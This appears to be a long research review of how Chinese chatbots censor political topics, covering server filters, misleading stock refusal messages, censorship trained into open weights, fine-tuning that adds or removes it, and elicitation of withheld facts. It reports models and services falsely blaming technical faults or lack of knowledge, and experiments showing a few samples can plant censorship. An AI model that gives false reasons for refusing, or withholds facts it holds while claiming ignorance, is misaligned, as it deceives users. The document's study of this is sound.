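When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input, it almost always did so in all five runs. Qwen's 165 input blocks, for instance, came from 33 questions, each blocked five times. A list of forbidden terms would produce this pattern, since the question is the same every time.

Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao also each blocked the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen was strictest in English, where it blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty at the input. It usually answered both in full in Chinese. The companies may keep separate lists for the two languages that nobody has fully reconciled. All four services blocked the question about Tiananmen Square and one about the meaning of "May 35th" in both Chinese scripts.

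Output blocks were far less consistent. The researchers counted each language version of a question separately for each service and found 349 that led to an output block at least once. Only 29 of these, or 8%, did so in all five runs.

Because the model's wording varies, even a completely fixed filter will stop one version of an answer and pass another. Ablove and colleagues found that the services most reliably blocked questions that are almost impossible to answer without a sensitive word or subject. When the script asked DeepSeek who leads China, the answer had to name Xi Jinping. When it asked Baidu-Chat about tensions between the United States and China, the answer tended to mention the territorial disputes in the South China Sea. The services blocked these answers in at least four of five runs in every language.

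This irregularity makes it harder to believe stock messages that give inability as the reason for not answering. If DeepSeek displays the message about its "scope" on Monday and answers the same question on Tuesday, the model's abilities have probably not changed overnight. The user may still think Monday's message was a glitch, particularly if the service blamed a technical fault.

### A complete answer about Xi Jinping

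Qwen cited a technical fault when it withdrew its two-sentence answer to "Who is the leader of China?" The answer contained only information that any Chinese newspaper would print. It named Xi Jinping, gave his title of president, and explained that he has considerable influence because of his position in the Communist Party.

In its place, the user saw "Uh-oh! There was an issue connecting to Qwen2.5-Max", followed by a "content security warning" that the output text might contain inappropriate content.

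The first part of this message is wrong, because the connection had worked well enough to deliver the entire answer before the server reported a failed inspection. The second part is roughly right, and it identifies the correct stage by referring to output text. Neither the message nor the researchers' record explains what was inappropriate. The president's name is the most likely trigger, because the other services treated the same question with similar caution. Kimi blocked the question at the input in simplified Chinese but not in traditional Chinese.

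### Who writes the stock messages

Network traffic shows that the model doesn't write the message a user sees after an input block. DeepSeek's server sends the filter code in place of an answer, so the page has no text from the model to display. The software inserts the sentence about "my current scope" whenever the code arrives, and "my" doesn't refer to anyone in particular. At Baidu-Chat, a script in the web page adds the sentence "Let's talk about a different topic" on the user's computer.

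| Service | Stock message | What the traffic shows | How well the message fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." | A filter code, before, during or instead of an answer | Hides the filter; misleading after an output block, when the model was already answering |
| Qwen | A content security warning about input or output text, sometimes with a connection problem | A failed inspection at the stage named | The warning is accurate but vague; the connection problem is false |
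| Kimi | "Sorry, I cannot provide this information. Please feel free to ask another question." | A filter code, sometimes after the server has sent links or part of an answer | Hides the filter and gives no reason |
| Doubao | "Sorry, I can't answer your question", with a pop-up suggesting another subject | The fixed sentence in one piece, sometimes after most of an answer | Hides the filter; wrong when most of the answer has already arrived |
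| Baidu-Chat | "Let's talk about a different topic" | A pop-up signal, or an answer that the page cuts short | Gives no reason |

The slides by Ablove and colleagues show the messages without naming the services. The table gives Kimi the message that remained after the other four were matched to their services. That message closely resembles the Kimi app's reply to JJ Jasser in 2026, so the reply was probably a stock message that the Kimi K3 model did not write.

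A message's wording alone is less reliable evidence of which company's filter produced it, because Radio Free Asia's testers received the sentence about scope from both Baidu's ERNIE Bot X1 and DeepSeek-R1.

The word "yet" in DeepSeek's other early message, about not knowing "how to approach this type of question yet", suggests a gap in the model's abilities that the company might one day fill. Tangermann, in *DeepSeek Starts to Explain Tiananmen Square Massacre, Then Gets Caught*, quotes a user who had asked whether Taiwan was a country. DeepSeek answered much as ChatGPT would, and then the answer was replaced by a message that the user recalled as something like "I'm not programmed to answer that kind of question yet". The first answer showed that the model could already approach the question.

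Besides the blocks, Ablove and colleagues recorded short refusals that arrived in the traffic as ordinary, completed answers, and they attribute these to the models' training. DeepSeek gave the one about "helpful and harmless responses" 36 times. Doubao gave 11 trained refusals, Kimi eight and Qwen two. On average, a question that drew a trained refusal did so in only three of its five runs.

DeepSeek's screen shows the stock message after an input block in the same way as a trained refusal. Both apologise in the first person, and each always uses the same wording, so repeating the question would not reveal which one the model wrote. A reader who knows the two sentences can use them as a clue, but the code in the network traffic shows which it was. In this study, the filters were a much more common cause than trained refusals, with 230 blocks compared with 36 refusals. The second figure excludes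 longer evasions and answers that repeat the official line.

When Baidu-Chat abandons a search, its server also sends the browser a field called "needClearHistory". The name suggests that the service removes the exchange from the conversation, which would leave the model with no record of the question. Ablove and colleagues did not test this.

### DeepSeek's own description of its filter

DeepSeek outlines one of its filters in the safety appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the model. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and the answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with review instructions. V3 writes an analysis of whether the answer breaks any of eleven rules, then lists the numbers of the rules it breaks. The system uses this result to decide whether to "retract" the conversation.

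Most of the rules cover violence, crime, insults, privacy, and medical or financial advice. The second rule, headed "Local Policies", requires answers to comply with local policies, laws and regulations. No rule mentions Tiananmen, Taiwan or the Communist Party. The company says its keyword list contains common terms from "ethical and safety scenarios", but has not published the list. If this filter removes answers about June 1989, V3 must be applying the rule about local policies or interpreting another rule broadly, such as the ban on creating "extreme social division".

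Under the outline, DeepSeek's service can produce a real reason for removing an answer, because V3 has to write one for every conversation it reviews. But the outline contains no step that passes this analysis to the user or to the model that wrote the answer. The user sees only the sentence about "scope". The model doesn't receive the analysis even when V3 itself wrote the answer, because the review is a separate request outside the chat.

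A review after each round of conversation would explain why some full answers disappear a moment after they are finished. In January 2025, Li tested DeepSeek in English and Chinese for the German broadcaster DW (*What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, 2025). In English, the chatbot wrote 677 words on the camps in Xinjiang, using terms such as "mass detention", and about 800 words on Tibet and the Dalai Lama. Both answers vanished within about two seconds of completion. In Chinese, it called the camps vocational training centres and accused the Dalai Lama of trying to split the motherland. Li does not report that either Chinese answer disappeared.

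The filter probably left the Chinese answers up because they already gave the official line. Its filtering of English answers was not thorough. DeepSeek deleted its answers on whether Taiwan is a sovereign state and on Taiwan's political parties, but apparently left up a 700-word answer on the artist Ai Weiwei that blamed his ban in China on his criticism of the government.

The published outline does not explain everything in the traffic. It describes a process that starts after a round of conversation is finished, but DeepSeek often blocked questions before any answer existed. The process first screens for keywords in the question, yet the Tank Man answer broke off at "Tiananmen", a word the user had not typed. The keyword list may be broad enough to include "tanks", but DeepSeek more likely runs other checks that the paper leaves out.

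*DeepSeek-R1* also reports how much the filter adds to the model's own refusals. The company tested 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. R1 refused 5.6% of them alone and 27.3% with the filter on, so roughly four out of five refusals that a user of the service would see on these questions come from the filter, not the model. For V3, refusals rose from 8.1% to 25.4%. None of the test's categories covers Chinese politics, so the filter's share may be different there.

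### An agent that stopped in mid-sentence

All five services in the traffic study were chat websites. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a Chinese model was used without its chat website. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers tried to find weaknesses in several AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as searching the web or sending email. One agent, Quinn, ran on Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5. It used the open-source agent software OpenClaw and exchanged messages with the researchers on the chat platform Discord.

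One of the researchers asked Quinn to look up the work of Can Rager, who had studied the topics that DeepSeek-R1 refuses to discuss. Quinn found the paper and began summarizing it. When it reached the findings, the text stopped and the message "An unknown error occurred" appeared. When the researcher asked for help finding the error log, Quinn started the summary again.

The researcher then asked for help with the error. Quinn did not address the request and wrote a longer summary, which broke off mid-sentence while describing R1's reasoning. A line in Chinese replaced the rest, with a refusal to answer the question for the time being and a suggestion for another one. The same error then appeared. In another test, Quinn stopped while drafting an answer about the 20-year prison sentence a Hong Kong court gave the newspaper publisher Jimmy Lai.

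Shapira and colleagues conclude that Moonshot's API cut the answers short because of their political content. They observed only a series of failures on sensitive subjects and the sudden Chinese sentence. Their case study contains no server log or filter code, and it reports no comparison with a copy of Kimi K2.5 on another company's servers, which would have run without Moonshot's filter.

The error text is poor evidence. Kimi's *Error codes*, Moonshot's list for programmers, includes a "content_filter" error, which appears when the input or the model's output triggers a "content safety review". But the message for that error is "The request was rejected because it was considered high risk". The list also has entries for server faults, but "An unknown error occurred" does not appear on it. OpenClaw or another program along the way may have replaced Moonshot's message with its own.

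The same phrase also appears when politics isn't involved. SynapseAI's *Large session context causes 'An unknown error occurred' with Kimi-K2.5*, a third-party summary of an OpenClaw bug report, describes it in a conversation of more than 77,000 tokens. The user had reached Kimi through Tencent rather than Moonshot, and the remedy was to start a new session.

The Chinese sentence is much better evidence for a filter. Quinn had been writing in English, and the sentence interrupted a word marking the start of R1's reasoning, with no space between them. Doubao's server similarly ends half-finished answers with a fixed apology. A model can change language or refuse without a filter, but it would usually finish the sentence first, and no error would follow. Moonshot's filter is therefore the most likely cause, though Shapira and colleagues did not prove it.

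Moonshot's documentation attributes such errors to a content review. If that was the cause here, the user got a vaguer explanation, because a program reported only an unknown error. Quinn, asked to investigate, simply resumed the task, and nothing in the published exchange suggests that the model was told why it had stopped. Programmers who use DeepSeek's API get a slightly more informative error message, "Content Exists Risk".

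The case can no longer be repeated on the original service. Moonshot retired Kimi K2.5 from its platform on 31 August 2026, according to Kimi's guide to using its models with OpenClaw. The open weights would still allow half of the missing comparison.

### Changes since March 2025

Ablove and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot. All five services changed between January 2025 and the completion of the study. Baidu-Chat, for example, began offering DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models alongside its own, so a refusal on Baidu's site might now come from a DeepSeek model. The researchers also warn that the services may stop sending the browser answers that they later withdraw. A company could do this by holding each answer until the output check has finished, though users would wait longer for the first words.

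Later work has continued to measure refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracks how systems from OpenAI and DeepSeek moderate content over time, but it does not examine the traffic between a browser and a chat service, so its results cannot update the counts of input and output blocks.

The filters themselves seem to remain. The blogger at Ludditus found that Qwen's chat withdrew two answers about Xi Jinping and North Korea in June 2026. Kimi's *Error reference*, which covers the newer K3.1 Pro model, still lists the "high risk" rejection, now under the heading "Blocked by model safety policy". Kimi's Chinese documentation calls the same rejection a refusal by content review. The English heading could easily lead a programmer to think the model had refused, when the error may have come from a check on the server.

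## Refusals and official answers that remain in the downloaded model

A researcher can test whether a refusal comes from the model or only from its maker's server by asking a downloaded copy the same question. Any refusals that remain come from the weights, unless the new host has added its own filter or instructions.

People who run Chinese models themselves often claim that the censorship is only in the apps. Another explanation, which sometimes appears in the chatbots' own answers, is that they or their users must respect the law. Running the downloaded model tests both explanations.

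ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* describes an early comparison of this kind, from 2024, with four Chinese models. The testers put political questions, such as whether China has the rule of law or rule by law, to each model on its Chinese platform and on Hugging Face, an American site that hosts open models. Baichuan and Alibaba's Qianwen (the Chinese name of Qwen) gave different answers on the two sites, and sometimes changed position when the testers repeated a question in the same language. DeepSeek kept to the party line on both.

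In June 2024 Leonard Lin examined the open weights of Alibaba's Qwen2. Willison (2024) summarised Lin's analysis on his blog and wrote that Alibaba had trained the model with government censorship in mind. A year later, Naseh and colleagues wrote that they believed DeepSeek's R1 was the first model to carry such censorship in its published weights. Lin's earlier analysis makes that unlikely, but researchers have examined R1 more thoroughly than any other model.

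### How Naseh and colleagues chose their questions

Naseh and colleagues wanted questions that R1 censors but other companies' models answer. They started with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but were archived by China Digital Times, an independent bilingual news site. They drew up a long list of sensitive keywords from these articles and used ChatGPT to help reduce it to 96 categories, such as Taiwan, the Great Leap Forward and the names of individual dissidents.

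OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote 1,164 questions on these subjects. Most of the final set came from Reddit and Twitter users. The researchers searched two collections of their posts, about 85 million each, for clearly worded English questions about China that contained one of the keywords.

The researchers removed every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, because a Chinese model that refuses such a question may simply be behaving like its American competitors. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party, largely because the prompts asked for things that would be dangerous in any country, such as help with hacking.

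Finally, the researchers put the remaining questions to R1 and kept the 10,030 that it refused or answered with a slogan. R1's censorship rate on the English set is therefore 100% by construction, so that figure does not measure how often R1 censors.

R1's censorship mostly took the form of official-line answers, which it gave to 97.3% of the questions without apologizing or giving a reason. It refused the other 2.7%, or about 270 questions.

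To compare subjects fairly, Naseh and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 categories and more than 90% of them in 86. It was most open about the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to mass famine around 1960, but still censored two-thirds of those questions. Because the categories came from censored articles, these figures measure how reliably R1 avoids forbidden subjects, not how it responds to questions about ordinary ones such as Chinese cooking or the Beijing metro.

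All the experiments used open weights, so DeepSeek's filters cannot account for the results. When the researchers gave R1 English translations of the archived articles, or Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and asked it to summarise or translate them, they found no sign of censorship. A simple keyword filter would have found forbidden words in the articles too, so R1's trained behaviour seems to depend on someone asking it a direct question.

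### The same questions in other languages and models

The researchers translated all 10,030 questions into Chinese, Korean and Farsi, and also tested several related models on the English versions. The table shows the results as shares of the full set.

| Model and language | Official-line answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| R1, English (the set chosen for this) | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| R1, Chinese | 99.6% | 0.02% |
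| R1, Korean | 81.3% | None |
| R1, Farsi | 61.1% | 0.05% |
| DeepSeek-V3, English | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Six models distilled from R1, English | 0.15–0.30%, both kinds together | (included at left) |
| QwQ-32B, English | Not counted | 0.13% (13 questions) |

The rate would probably have fallen somewhat from 100% even if the researchers had repeated the questions in English, because R1's answers vary and the researchers had kept only its failures. But that cannot explain a fall to 61% in Farsi. Naseh and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may have focused more on some languages than others in training.

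In Chinese, R1 refused about two of 10,030 questions. Chinese speakers who run the model at home would nearly always get the official line on these questions.

DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored far less than R1 when the researchers tested it through Microsoft's cloud service. Most of V3's 48 refusals concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. The questions were chosen based on R1's failures, which biases the comparison against R1, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap, so DeepSeek must have post-trained the two models quite differently.

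DeepSeek itself released the six distilled models, trained on about 800,000 samples. Each censored between 15 and 30 of the 10,030 questions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites this research for the claim that R1's censorship transfers to its distilled models, but these counts show very little transfer. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a similar loss of censorship in another distilled model. The original DeepSeek model responded that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the distilled model responded that evidence shows the state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

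Only a few refusals transferred to the distilled models. When asked how questions about Tiananmen Square were affecting "our virtual citizen credits", one of these models introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 and then repeated R1's sentence about "helpful and harmless responses" word for word. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that a few censored samples had ended up in the training material.

Researchers tested how many official-line answers it takes to teach a model to censor. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning problems plus some of R1's official-line answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these answers, the model censored its responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. It also began to censor Chinese subjects not covered in the added answers.

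With only ten samples, the average rate was 82%. It rose to 98.5% when the researchers replaced the ten answers with the refusal about "helpful and harmless responses", possibly because a repeated sentence is easier to memorise. Because the training text included the stated reason, the small model learned to refuse and to call itself helpful and harmless together, without any explanation of why Taiwan might be harmful. R1 may have acquired its version of the sentence in a similar way, but DeepSeek has not published the samples that would settle this.

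### Where the app does most of the censoring

QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. When Naseh and colleagues ran its weights without Alibaba's service, it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, most of them about 4 June 1989. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website. The researchers give no figures for the website and could not see how its extra layer worked, but the difference must come from the service, whether from a filter or instructions to the model.

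The claim that only the app censors is nearly right for refusals by QwQ-32B, but wrong for R1. For V3, it depends on the question, and Tiananmen is among the subjects where the claim is most likely to fail. The QwQ count covers only clear refusals, so it doesn't measure how often the model gave a softer version of the official line, though the researchers saw no strong pattern of censorship.

One of QwQ's 13 refusals gives a legal reason. Asked to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square, the model apologised, called the topic highly sensitive and advised "being mindful of local laws and cultural contexts", without specifying whose laws. It was running on its own weights, without Alibaba's filter.

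### Chinese and foreign models on the same questions

Pan and Xu compared models from different countries rather than the same model run in different places. They used APIs, so a refusal in their data could come from the weights or from a filter on a company's servers. Their study is less useful for finding where a particular refusal comes from than for explaining why Chinese models as a group behave differently.

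Their 145 questions drew on events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the questions in Chinese, whereas the downloaded R1 model refused almost none of Naseh and colleagues' Chinese questions. A filter on DeepSeek's servers could explain part of that gap, but so could differences in the questions or the model version.

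Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, meaning those that left out the essential facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10% for models from outside China. BaiChuan refused more than any other model, so a model that refuses often does not necessarily get the facts wrong when it answers.

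Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question and others left out the main point. When asked about internet censorship, one model described how the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" but didn't mention blocking. Another called Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. That model may lack the correct facts, which is a separate question from whether it censors.

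The answers were also short. BaiChuan's averaged 172 Chinese characters, and the Chinese models' answers were still shorter than the other models' when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

Pan and Xu's concern about polite replies that hide censorship also applies to everyday requests. DeepSeek refused to give them travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall near Beijing, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A tourist would have little reason to suspect that the refusal was political. Pan and Xu expect such replies to harm mainly people who want background on a subject they know little about, since someone who asks about Tiananmen to test the chatbot already knows the answer.

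### Training data or deliberate tuning

A Chinese model could give the official line without anyone deliberately training it to. Decades of censorship have removed a great deal from the Chinese-language internet, and state media have filled much of the space, so a model trained on this text may repeat it. Other possible reasons are that Chinese companies serve customers with different tastes or have had less money and computing power.

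Pan and Xu tested these explanations in two ways, first by comparing languages. If the training text were responsible, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The Chinese models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. This comparison doesn't rule out the training text as the cause, because a Chinese company can also filter the English text it trains on, though that would be a deliberate restriction too.

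They then looked separately at 30 of their questions on less sensitive subjects, which the government either allows people to discuss or has publicised its own account of. They checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each. The Chinese models refused much less often on these questions, and the gap between them and the foreign models narrowed. If weak technology or different customers explained the gap, they would probably affect these questions too.

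The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused much less often than the three Chinese models released later. This is a hint that timing mattered, but Pan and Xu do not put much weight on it, because ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its openness.

The study concludes that companies probably restrict political answers intentionally to comply with the government. It also cautions that its evidence is observational, comparing models rather than tracking a change in the rules, and cannot prove that regulation caused the difference. Training data and engineering choices may still contribute.

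Other tests of the effect of language had mixed results. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes a test by SpeechMap.ai, which put 50 sensitive questions to several Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as a control. The models showed a stronger bias towards the state in Chinese than in the other languages. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* found the opposite on ten questions about Taiwan in February 2026. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese and one in English, and Kimi K2.5 passed two in Chinese and one in English.

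Ju-Chun Ko, the Taiwanese legislator who wrote that paper, suspects that the companies aim their propaganda at English speakers. Ten questions are too few to support that conclusion, and a difference of one answer, as with Kimi, could easily be chance. An answer also had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass, so a neutral account of the dispute would fail. Ko scored server errors that suggest a filter the same way as evasive replies from the model. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed all ten questions in both languages, but we can't tell from its score whether the model or a filter was responsible.

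American models provide better evidence of what training data can do by itself, because nobody suspects their makers of working for Beijing. In a *Nature* study of how Chinese state media influence language models, Waight et al. (2026) asked several models the same political questions in Chinese and English. According to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 84% with GPT-4o and 88.2% with Claude Opus.

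To test the cause, researchers took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen almost no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 news items scripted by the state. It then gave a friendlier answer about China than the unmodified model nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 items, it called China a democracy instead of an autocracy. The experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, but the selected articles were a more concentrated source of it than the open internet. The researchers could not examine how Claude or GPT-4o were trained, and they did not find that Beijing had manipulated either.

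In Pan and Xu's study, however, GPT-4o answered every question in Chinese. Chinese training text can apparently make a model's answers more favourable to Beijing without making it refuse. A *People's Daily* report, for example, contains the party's opinions but doesn't show an AI assistant declining to answer. Refusals are therefore stronger evidence of post-training than official-line answers, which could come from the training text, post-training or both.

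R1's empty reasoning traces suggest that its official-line answers also come from post-training. The traces were empty in the censored replies that Naseh and colleagues collected. A model could learn to skip its reasoning from sample answers that lack it, but would not learn this from newspaper articles about Taiwan. The small Qwen model in the Taiwan experiment also skipped its reasoning more often as the researchers added more censored samples, even on questions about biology, chemistry and physics.

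### Newer models and the companies that test them

In Aleph Alpha's benchmark of September 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the 967 sensitive questions, according to Jarvis AI. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a balanced answer to 70%, and Mistral Small, a French model, to 92%. Aleph Alpha sells what it calls sovereign AI to governments and companies and tries to set itself apart from Chinese competitors, so it benefits if the difference looks large. But it published its method and sample answers, which others can check.

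Chinese models sometimes repeat the official line even when the user hasn't mentioned China. Asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending how China manages the internet. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), describes the same pattern in answers about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messages in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter.

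A filter is unlikely to have produced these passages. The filters in the traffic study could stop an answer and supply an apology, but they did not write arguments about internet governance. The model itself has to write such text, because of either its training or a system prompt. The behavior also resembles the result of the Taiwan experiment, in which the censorship spread to subjects outside the training samples.

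The clearest evidence from the companies comes from tests that change only the weights. If a modified copy stops censoring its answers to the same questions, the original weights must have been responsible. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported such a test on 2 October 2026. Hirundo, an Israeli cybersecurity start-up, gave Qwen 500 prompts on 15 topics. It judged 89.8% of the answers to sensitive political prompts to be censored, biased or aligned with propaganda. After Hirundo edited the weights, the figure was 2.8%.

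Nous Research, an AI company in Texas, did something similar with Qwen3.8-27B. In Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*, the company reports that answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1% after further training that was tiny compared with the original training. Nous concludes that Alibaba added the bias late in training and superficially. But the model's score for factual accuracy rose from 2.32 to only 2.98 out of 5, according to iXBT's *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*.

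The 89.8% and 22% figures differ partly because the companies asked different questions. Nous's 803 prompts covered seven areas, including the environment, data protection and free markets, where there may be little for a Chinese model to censor. Hirundo's percentage covers sensitive political prompts and counts bias as well as censorship. Neither figure is a general censorship rate for Qwen.

Both companies publish or plan to publish the modified model that does so well in their own test. Multiverse Computing (2026) likewise offers altered versions of two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1, which it tested on an internal benchmark. A large contrast between the original and modified models helps all three companies advertise their work. The direction of the change is credible because several groups have found it independently, but someone without a commercial interest needs to confirm the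 exact percentages.

A hobbyist's test gives some reason to doubt that the bias in Qwen3.8-27B is always easy to remove. FriendliAI's *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA*, a page for a modified version of the model, reports that the original passed 10 of 18 items on subjects that China censors. It failed all three attempts at several items about Tiananmen, including a neutrally worded one. Further training raised the score to only 12, although the same training material had raised the previous generation of Qwen to 18. The test is tiny, and the same person wrote the questions and modified the model, but the failures clustered around Tiananmen, which also accounts for most of the refusals by V3 and QwQ.

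Researchers may not be able to repeat the comparison on the most advanced Chinese models. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen without releasing the weights. Outsiders can't test a model separately from the company's service without its weights, even if they can see that the service refuses.

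### What the law can explain

CBS News found that Qwen often refuses questions about Tiananmen and "remind[s] you that your questions should comply with the relevant laws and regulations". This wording puts the duty to comply on the user, in this case an American news organisation. The Interim Measures do not cover private copies abroad, so a copy of Qwen in Chicago that gives this reason is citing rules that do not apply to the conversation.

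The law may still explain how the refusal got into the weights. A company has to pass a security assessment before it can offer a chatbot in China. Pan and Xu cite the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, on audits in which the internet regulator checked how models answered politically sensitive questions. They also quote the regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, after which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies became better at blocking political content. Such inspections give a company a motive to train its model to refuse. If it then publishes the same weights for everyone, which is cheaper than training a second model for foreigners, the downloaded model will refuse too.

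This indirect explanation does not cover every case. Nvidia, an American company, does not need Beijing's approval to publish a model in the United States, yet Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17% of the answers from Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2. About 3,500 of the 9.3 million records used for the model's further training came from DeepSeek and Qwen models. Aleph Alpha thinks the model picked up the behaviour from these records, and the Taiwan experiment makes that plausible, though nobody has proved it. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some models Japanese companies built from Chinese ones also kept Chinese political positions. Chinese law may have shaped the original models, but it did not require anything of the Japanese companies or Nvidia.

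A model can also cite Chinese law when its makers never had to follow it. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, had researchers in Australia ask ten commercial models for political material such as protest flyers. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer they requested against Donald Trump and King Charles, but refused all five against Xi Jinping. Osmonbekov reports that one of these refusals included the claim that criticism of government leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. The model could have learned this from ordinary news coverage. The claim is broadly true, but Chinese law gave Meta no legal reason to withhold a flyer from someone in Australia.

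A chatbot's claim that it must obey Chinese law is most accurate about the company and the company's service in China. The claim may also explain why someone trained the model to refuse. But it does not describe what happens when a private copy refuses, because the copy would write the same refusal on an offline laptop, with no regulator watching and no developer filter running.

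## Whether the models lack the facts they decline to give

When a chatbot replies that it has no information, it makes a claim about what the model learned, rather than giving an outside reason such as the law. Researchers can test that claim by trying to get the information out of the model. In 2024, for example, iFlytek's Spark replied that it had not learned enough about 4 June 1989.

A model's claim that it lacks a fact may be true, especially when the subject is obscure, but the model may also have learned the fact and be withholding it. Sometimes it gives a false answer instead, which is harder to interpret because it can do so whether or not it has learned the fact. One model in Pan and Xu's study called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, and it may or may not have learned who he was.

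The simplest way to tell these cases apart is to ask the same question many times. Because answers are partly random, a model that learned a fact but usually withholds it will probably state it occasionally. A model that never learned the fact can only guess, and its guesses should vary.

### Ninety questions and 1,500 facts

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, ran a large test of this kind on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer. They were looking for ways to make models answer honestly and to detect when they don't. Researchers usually test such methods on models they have trained to lie, but those may behave quite differently from models that mislead people in ordinary use, such as these Chinese ones.

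OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects: Covid, the Dalai Lama, Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward, Hong Kong, Liu Xiaobo, Taiwan, Tiananmen Square in 1989, Tibet, the Uyghurs, Xi Jinping and Xinjiang. The researchers put all 960 questions to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B five times each, and another OpenAI model scored the answers for accuracy. They kept the 100 questions with the lowest scores, used ten to tune their methods and reserved the other 90 for the test.

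The researchers also needed a list of facts that a good answer should contain, so they had GPT-4.1 mini, an American model that answers such questions freely, answer each question 20 times. They broke its answers into single facts, merged the duplicates and kept the facts that appeared at least three times and that Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated as correct. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. The facts for a question about why the authorities detained Liu Xiaobo in late 2008 include that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for political reform, and that it drew on Czechoslovakia's Charter 77.

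Each model then answered each question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash marked the refusals and gave every other answer an "honesty score" from 0 to 100. It also checked whether the answer mentioned, omitted or contradicted each reference fact. Despite its name, the honesty score measures accuracy and completeness, so a truthful answer that the model had no information about Charter 08 would score very low.

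In the study by Casademunt and colleagues, language models wrote the questions, supplied the facts and marked the answers, so small differences between scores are unreliable. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) had a person and three AI judges sort answers on similar subjects, and the AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as the person did. Sorting answers into his eight categories is harder than checking whether an answer contains a particular fact, but the marking in the larger study may have similar faults. The main differences that Casademunt and colleagues found are too large for marking errors to explain.

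### What the models could supply

In its ordinary answers, Qwen3-32B averaged 42.8 for honesty and mentioned 45% of the reference facts. It contradicted at least one of them in 37% of its answers and refused only 6% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 17.2 and refused 18% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini scored 94.0, though it had an advantage because the reference facts came from its own answers.

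Qwen3-32B did much better when the researchers considered all ten of its answers to a question together. For 69% of the facts, it then gave more correct statements than contradictions. Facts missing from one answer appeared in another. When asked how Liu Xiaobo's relatives fared after he won the Nobel Peace Prize, it once replied that the government gave no one special treatment because of a connection with him. In another answer, it wrote that family members were often monitored.

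Even a rare correct answer is good evidence of knowledge. A model running without web search can draw only on the question and its training, and it is unlikely to produce the name Charter 77 by chance. Nine false answers do not undo this evidence, because a model can write something false about a subject it has learned. The evidence is weaker for facts that can be guessed from the question's wording, such as that a dissident's relatives had a hard time.

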